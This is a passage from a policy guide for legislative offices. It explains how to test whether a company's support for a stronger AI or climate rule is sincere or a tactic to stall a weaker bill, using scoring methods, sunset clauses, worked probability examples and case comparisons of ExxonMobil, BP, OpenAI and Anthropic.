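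The timing of an endorsement is probably the weakest of the six signs. Companies comment on policies when legislators are considering them, so sincere endorsements also tend to appear when a bill is moving. OpenAI's interest in federal rules, for example, wasn't new in August 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal licensing agency in May 2023, before SB 1047 existed. A company can also keep a permanent endorsement on its website to cite whenever it needs one. An office can learn more by asking what the company did for the stronger rule in years when no weaker bill was moving.

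The company's reply should cover trade groups, because a company can praise a bill while an association it pays opposes it. PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations, treats it as a red flag when a company doesn't disclose how much it pays such groups. An office can send the company its association's letter against the bill and ask which parts it agrees with. Silence is only weak evidence that the company's support is tactical, because other members can pressure it to stay quiet.

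Some stronger standards are easy to follow voluntarily. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits starting in 2028. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, the fee can't depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that says it wants even stricter audits could hire an auditor on these terms now.

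Some standards can't be followed voluntarily, since nobody can pay a carbon tax that doesn't exist and a developer can't license itself. A company may also voluntarily adopt only the cheap parts of a standard and stop when people lose interest. Even a company that follows the whole standard may lobby against making it compulsory, perhaps because it wants to be able to stop.

### Scoring a company's lobbying

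An office that deals with many companies may want to record their answers consistently. InfluenceMap, a think tank, does this for about 600 companies on climate policy. Its *LobbyMap Methodology* explains how it gathers evidence from sources such as company websites, executives' statements and comments to regulators, then compares each company's position with outside benchmarks. InfluenceMap's scoring guide runs from −2 to +2, with +1 for a statement of support for renewable-energy legislation and +2 for a letter to a policymaker supporting emissions standards.

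InfluenceMap then scores the company from 0 to 100 for its own lobbying and separately for the lobbying of its trade groups. A group counts for more if the company has a seat on its board. A third number measures how actively the company lobbies, whichever side it takes. If that number is below 5, InfluenceMap doesn't score the company's position, so a company can't earn a good score with an occasional speech.

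The method also separates general statements, such as support for climate regulation, from positions on particular policies, such as a carbon tax. An office could do the same for AI by recording a general statement such as "supports federal rules" on one line and the company's position on each bill on another. OpenAI's entry for August 2024 would have shown support for federal rules on the first line and opposition to SB 1047 on the second.

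A company's overall score can be misleading about its position on a particular bill. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Climate Policy Footprint* (2021) ranked BP ninth among the companies doing most to obstruct climate policy, and mentioned BP's lobbying for natural gas in Europe. That year BP supported the cap-and-trade bill that passed in Washington State. A Washington legislator who relied on the ranking would have expected BP to oppose the bill.

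Evidence more than three years old also has little effect on a company's score, according to InfluenceMap, which keeps it on file so that users can see how the company's position has changed. Discounting old evidence is fair to a company that really has changed its mind, but an office that wants to know whether a new position will last should read the old letters too.

InfluenceMap's main benchmark for scoring companies is the findings of the UN climate panel, and AI policy has no equivalent body. An office would have to choose its own benchmark, and a different choice could reverse a company's score. The simplest benchmark is the text of the bill before the legislature. InfluenceMap acknowledges that it can't see private meetings or how companies make decisions internally, so a similar system for AI would have missed Anthropic's draft until it leaked.

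### Offering to end the rule when a stronger one arrives

An office can learn the most by offering the company a version of the present bill that expires once a stronger law takes effect. A company that opposes a state bill only because it wants Congress to act should find this attractive, since a stronger federal law would replace the state rule.

A type 1 company should accept. In the earlier example, it values the federal law at 100, the state law at 40 and the status quo at 0. Suppose it thinks Congress has a one-in-two chance of acting if the state bill fails, so refusing the offer is worth 50. Accepting is worth 40, plus 60 times the chance that Congress still acts. The company should refuse only if it thinks the state law would cut that chance from one in two to less than one in six.

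Types 2 and 3 will resist, because they would have to comply with the state rule in the meantime. A refusal therefore doesn't prove bad faith, but it does make it hard to believe that the company objects only because the rule comes from a state.

The office can learn more from a refusal by offering to delay the state rule for two years and cancel it if a stronger federal law passes first. Suppose a type 2 company would lose 20 under the state rule but thinks Congress is 90 percent likely to act within those two years. Its expected loss falls to 2, so it has little reason to fight hard. A type 3 company that privately expects Congress to do nothing still faces nearly the full loss. If a company says a federal law is coming soon but fights the delayed bill as hard as the original, it probably doesn't believe its own forecast, or it objects to something else in the bill.

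States have been writing clauses like this for more than twenty years, especially in electronics recycling laws. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 70A.500.330* (2006) and the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS §339D-12* (2008) both refer to a national program that "substantially meets the intent" of the state law. California's recycling law instead lists what the federal law must do, as CDTFA's *Covered Electronic Waste Recycling Fee* (2026) shows. For AI, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text of SB 53, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) contains the full text of the bill that OpenAI backed.

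| State law or bill | What happens when federal rules arrive | How strong the federal rules must be |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, electronics recycling | The state law becomes void | They must substantially meet the state law's intent, including a way to pay for recycling |
| Hawaii, electronics recycling | Part of the state law counts as repealed | They must substantially meet that part's intent |
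| California, electronics recycling | State agencies stop applying the law | They must cover all the devices, give the state at least as much money and bar dangerous exports |
| California SB 53 | Developers may follow federal incident-reporting rules instead | Reporting must be equivalent or stricter |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers may follow the federal rules instead of the state's | Reporting and audits must be equivalent or stricter |
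| Illinois SB 3444 (not a law) | The act stops applying | Any "overlapping requirements" are enough |

New York's law has a similar clause, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but only Illinois adds the condition about audits. The clauses in SB 53 and SB 315 are more cautious than the offer described above, because they keep the state law in force. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rules and then breaks them has also broken the state law. If the federal rules weaken, the state can withdraw its approval.

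By supporting Illinois's SB 315, OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted something close to this offer. Crowell & Moring quotes OpenAI as calling the bill "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". A company that accepted such a clause in Illinois and rejected it in another state should be able to explain why.

A company can accept the offer and then make the condition so weak that almost any federal law would meet it. Under SB 3444, a federal law requiring a one-page report might have been enough. That bill is an imperfect example, because ending it would also have ended the liability shield that developers wanted, but legislators should still avoid its wording. "Substantially meets the intent" is better, though people could argue in court for years about what it means. California's list for electronics is safer, and so is naming a state official to decide.

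An office also needs to define "stronger", because a federal law could shorten the deadline for reporting incidents and be weaker on everything else. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests that federal agencies should be able to set formal standards and hold companies to them. An office could make that power one of its conditions, along with audits and reporting.

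The state gives up very little by making this offer. If Congress passed a ceiling, it would override the state law with or without the clause, so the clause matters only if Congress leaves state laws in place. For the same reason, the clause can't protect a state from a weak federal ceiling. Only Congress can do that, by making its law a floor, as federal medical-privacy rules generally are.

A plain expiry date, or *sunset*, like the three-year limit on preemption in the June 2026 discussion draft, is a less informative offer. A type 3 company might accept a state rule that expired in three years regardless of what Congress did, especially if the company expected to block its renewal.

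The offer also doesn't suit every case. If a company's stronger rule is a treaty or a global standards body, it may be unclear when the rule has taken effect. The office would have to choose a recognizable event, such as the United States joining an agreement with named inspection powers.

### Adding up the signs

No single answer settles the question, but an office can combine them. To use invented numbers, suppose the office starts by thinking there is a 40 percent chance that a company's support for the stronger rule is tactical. Out of 100 such companies, 40 would be supporting the rule tactically and 60 sincerely.

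The office asks what text the company would accept, and the company won't name any. Suppose that 40 of every 100 companies are tactical and 60 are sincere, and that 60 percent of the tactical companies and 20 percent of the sincere ones would refuse to answer. Then 24 tactical companies and 12 sincere ones would refuse, so the refusal raises the chance that this company is tactical from 40 to 67 percent.

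Next the office learns that the company has never put any money or effort into the stronger rule. If this is true of half the remaining tactical companies and a quarter of the sincere ones, 12 tactical and 3 sincere companies are left, and the chance that the company's support is tactical is 80 percent.

The second step is valid only if the second sign is independent of the first. If the company refuses to name acceptable text in a letter and refuses again at a hearing, the second refusal adds no new information, and the office should keep its estimate at 67 percent. Many overlaps are less obvious. For example, a newspaper story about a company's lobbying and a senator's complaint about it may both come from the same lobbying report.

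Suppose instead that the office knows only that the company supports the passable rule, and that sincere companies are five times as likely as tactical ones to support it. If 50 percent of sincere companies and 10 percent of tactical ones would do so, then among 100 companies, 40 of them tactical, 30 sincere and 4 tactical companies would support the rule. The chance that the company's motive is tactical therefore falls from 40 percent to about 12 percent.

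Opposition to the passable rule changes the estimate less. Suppose half of the 60 sincere companies are type 1 and half are type 2, and that every type 2 and type 3 company opposes the bill but no type 1 company does. The opponents would then be 40 tactical companies and 30 sincere ones, so the chance that an opponent is tactical would rise only to 57 percent.

The starting estimate also affects the result. An office that began at 20 percent and saw the same two independent signs would end at 60 percent, not 80. Two offices can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about the company, so it helps if each writes down its starting estimate.

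### What the questions would have shown at the time

The following table applies the six questions to four companies, using only what was public at each date. The rule that could pass was the federal cap-and-trade bill for Exxon, the Washington State carbon fee for BP, SB 1047 for OpenAI, and SB 315, which was on its way to the governor, for Anthropic.

| Question | ExxonMobil, early 2010 | BP, November 2018 | OpenAI, late August 2024 | Anthropic, late June 2026 |
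|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the passable rule if the alternative fails? | No | No | Didn't say, and opposed the bill | Yes, testified for it |
| Specific objections and acceptable text? | Few for the federal bill, but detailed proposals for California's program | Clear objections, but nobody could amend the measure | Asked for no amendments | Amendments addressed some of its concerns |
| Drafted the alternative or worked for it? | Named no tax rate and hadn't endorsed a House carbon-tax bill | Backed a federal plan with a stated price | Endorsed three federal bills, none with duties for developers | Published a detailed framework, but no bill text |
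| Endorsed it only when the passable rule gained ground? | Mostly, yes | No, it had called for a national carbon price in 2007 | No, but it repeated the point a week before the vote | No, it supported both at once |
| Trade groups agree? | The main oil trade group hadn't endorsed a carbon tax | The main oil trade group hadn't endorsed a carbon tax | Not clear | Three technology groups opposed the bill, but Anthropic's ties to them aren't clear |
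| Follows the stronger standard now? | Can't pay a tax alone | Can't pay a tax alone | Had promised safety evaluations | In part, through its own safety policy |
| Best reading at the time | Type 2 or 3 | Type 2, with type 3 possible | Type 3 slightly ahead of type 2 | Type 1 |

The fallback question separates Anthropic from the other three companies but doesn't distinguish those three from one another. The questions about text and effort are more useful for that. BP explained what it thought was wrong with the Washington fee and had backed a federal plan that included a carbon price. OpenAI did neither in its 2024 letter. Exxon is harder to place, because it made a serious proposal to California but almost none to Congress.

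The answers can change within a few months. OpenAI would have looked like type 1 in June 2026, when it too had supported SB 315. Anthropic's answers would have looked worse in October, after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, though its type might not have changed. An office that had asked for bill text as well as principles would have been more likely to notice the gap between them.

The table omits Google, Meta and Microsoft because they offered no stronger rule in place of SB 1047. An office should still ask them the same questions, especially the one about trade groups.

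### The cost of each mistake

How sure an office should be before it treats support as tactical depends on what it would lose by being wrong. An office that trusts a tactical company may put off a bill that could have passed, but dismissing a sincere company may lose it an ally that could have helped pass this bill or the next.

California's experience suggests how much can be lost when a bill fails. SB 53, which came a year after the veto of SB 1047, was much weaker. For example, the maximum penalty for a repeat violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing power fell from $30 million to $1 million, based on the terms listed in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

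OpenAI's letter probably didn't cause the veto, so these losses don't measure what one endorsement can do. A later bill can also be stronger, as when Illinois added the audits that New York had dropped. But a legislator who agrees to wait has no guarantee that the next version will contain as much as the current one.

Wrongly dismissing an ally can also do harm. If Amodei is right about what governors need from large developers, an office that insults the one willing developer may lose the governor's signature as well as the developer's endorsement. Other companies will also have a reason not to ask for strict rules if they see a company that does so get more abuse than one that asks for nothing.

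An office can work out a rough cutoff by dividing the harm of losing a sincere ally by the sum of that harm and the harm of being stalled. If it rates losing the ally at 20 and being stalled at 40, the cutoff is 20 ÷ 60, or about 33 percent, so it should treat the support as tactical whether it puts the chance of that at 67 or 80 percent. If the governor won't sign without this company's support, the office might rate losing the ally at 100. The cutoff then rises to 71 percent, and the office should keep working with the company at 67 percent but not at 80.

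The office can often welcome the company's support for a federal law, ask for help in drafting it, and still keep the state bill on the calendar. A sincere company may be annoyed by this, but it has little reason to abandon a federal law it wants. If the company's support is tactical, it gets some good publicity but fails to delay the state bill.

This becomes harder near the end of a session. In January, an office can spend three weeks on a company's proposed amendments, even if it suspects that the company is stalling. In the last week of August, the same delay could kill a California bill, so the office should ask for the company's final text by a fixed day and hold the vote whether or not it arrives.
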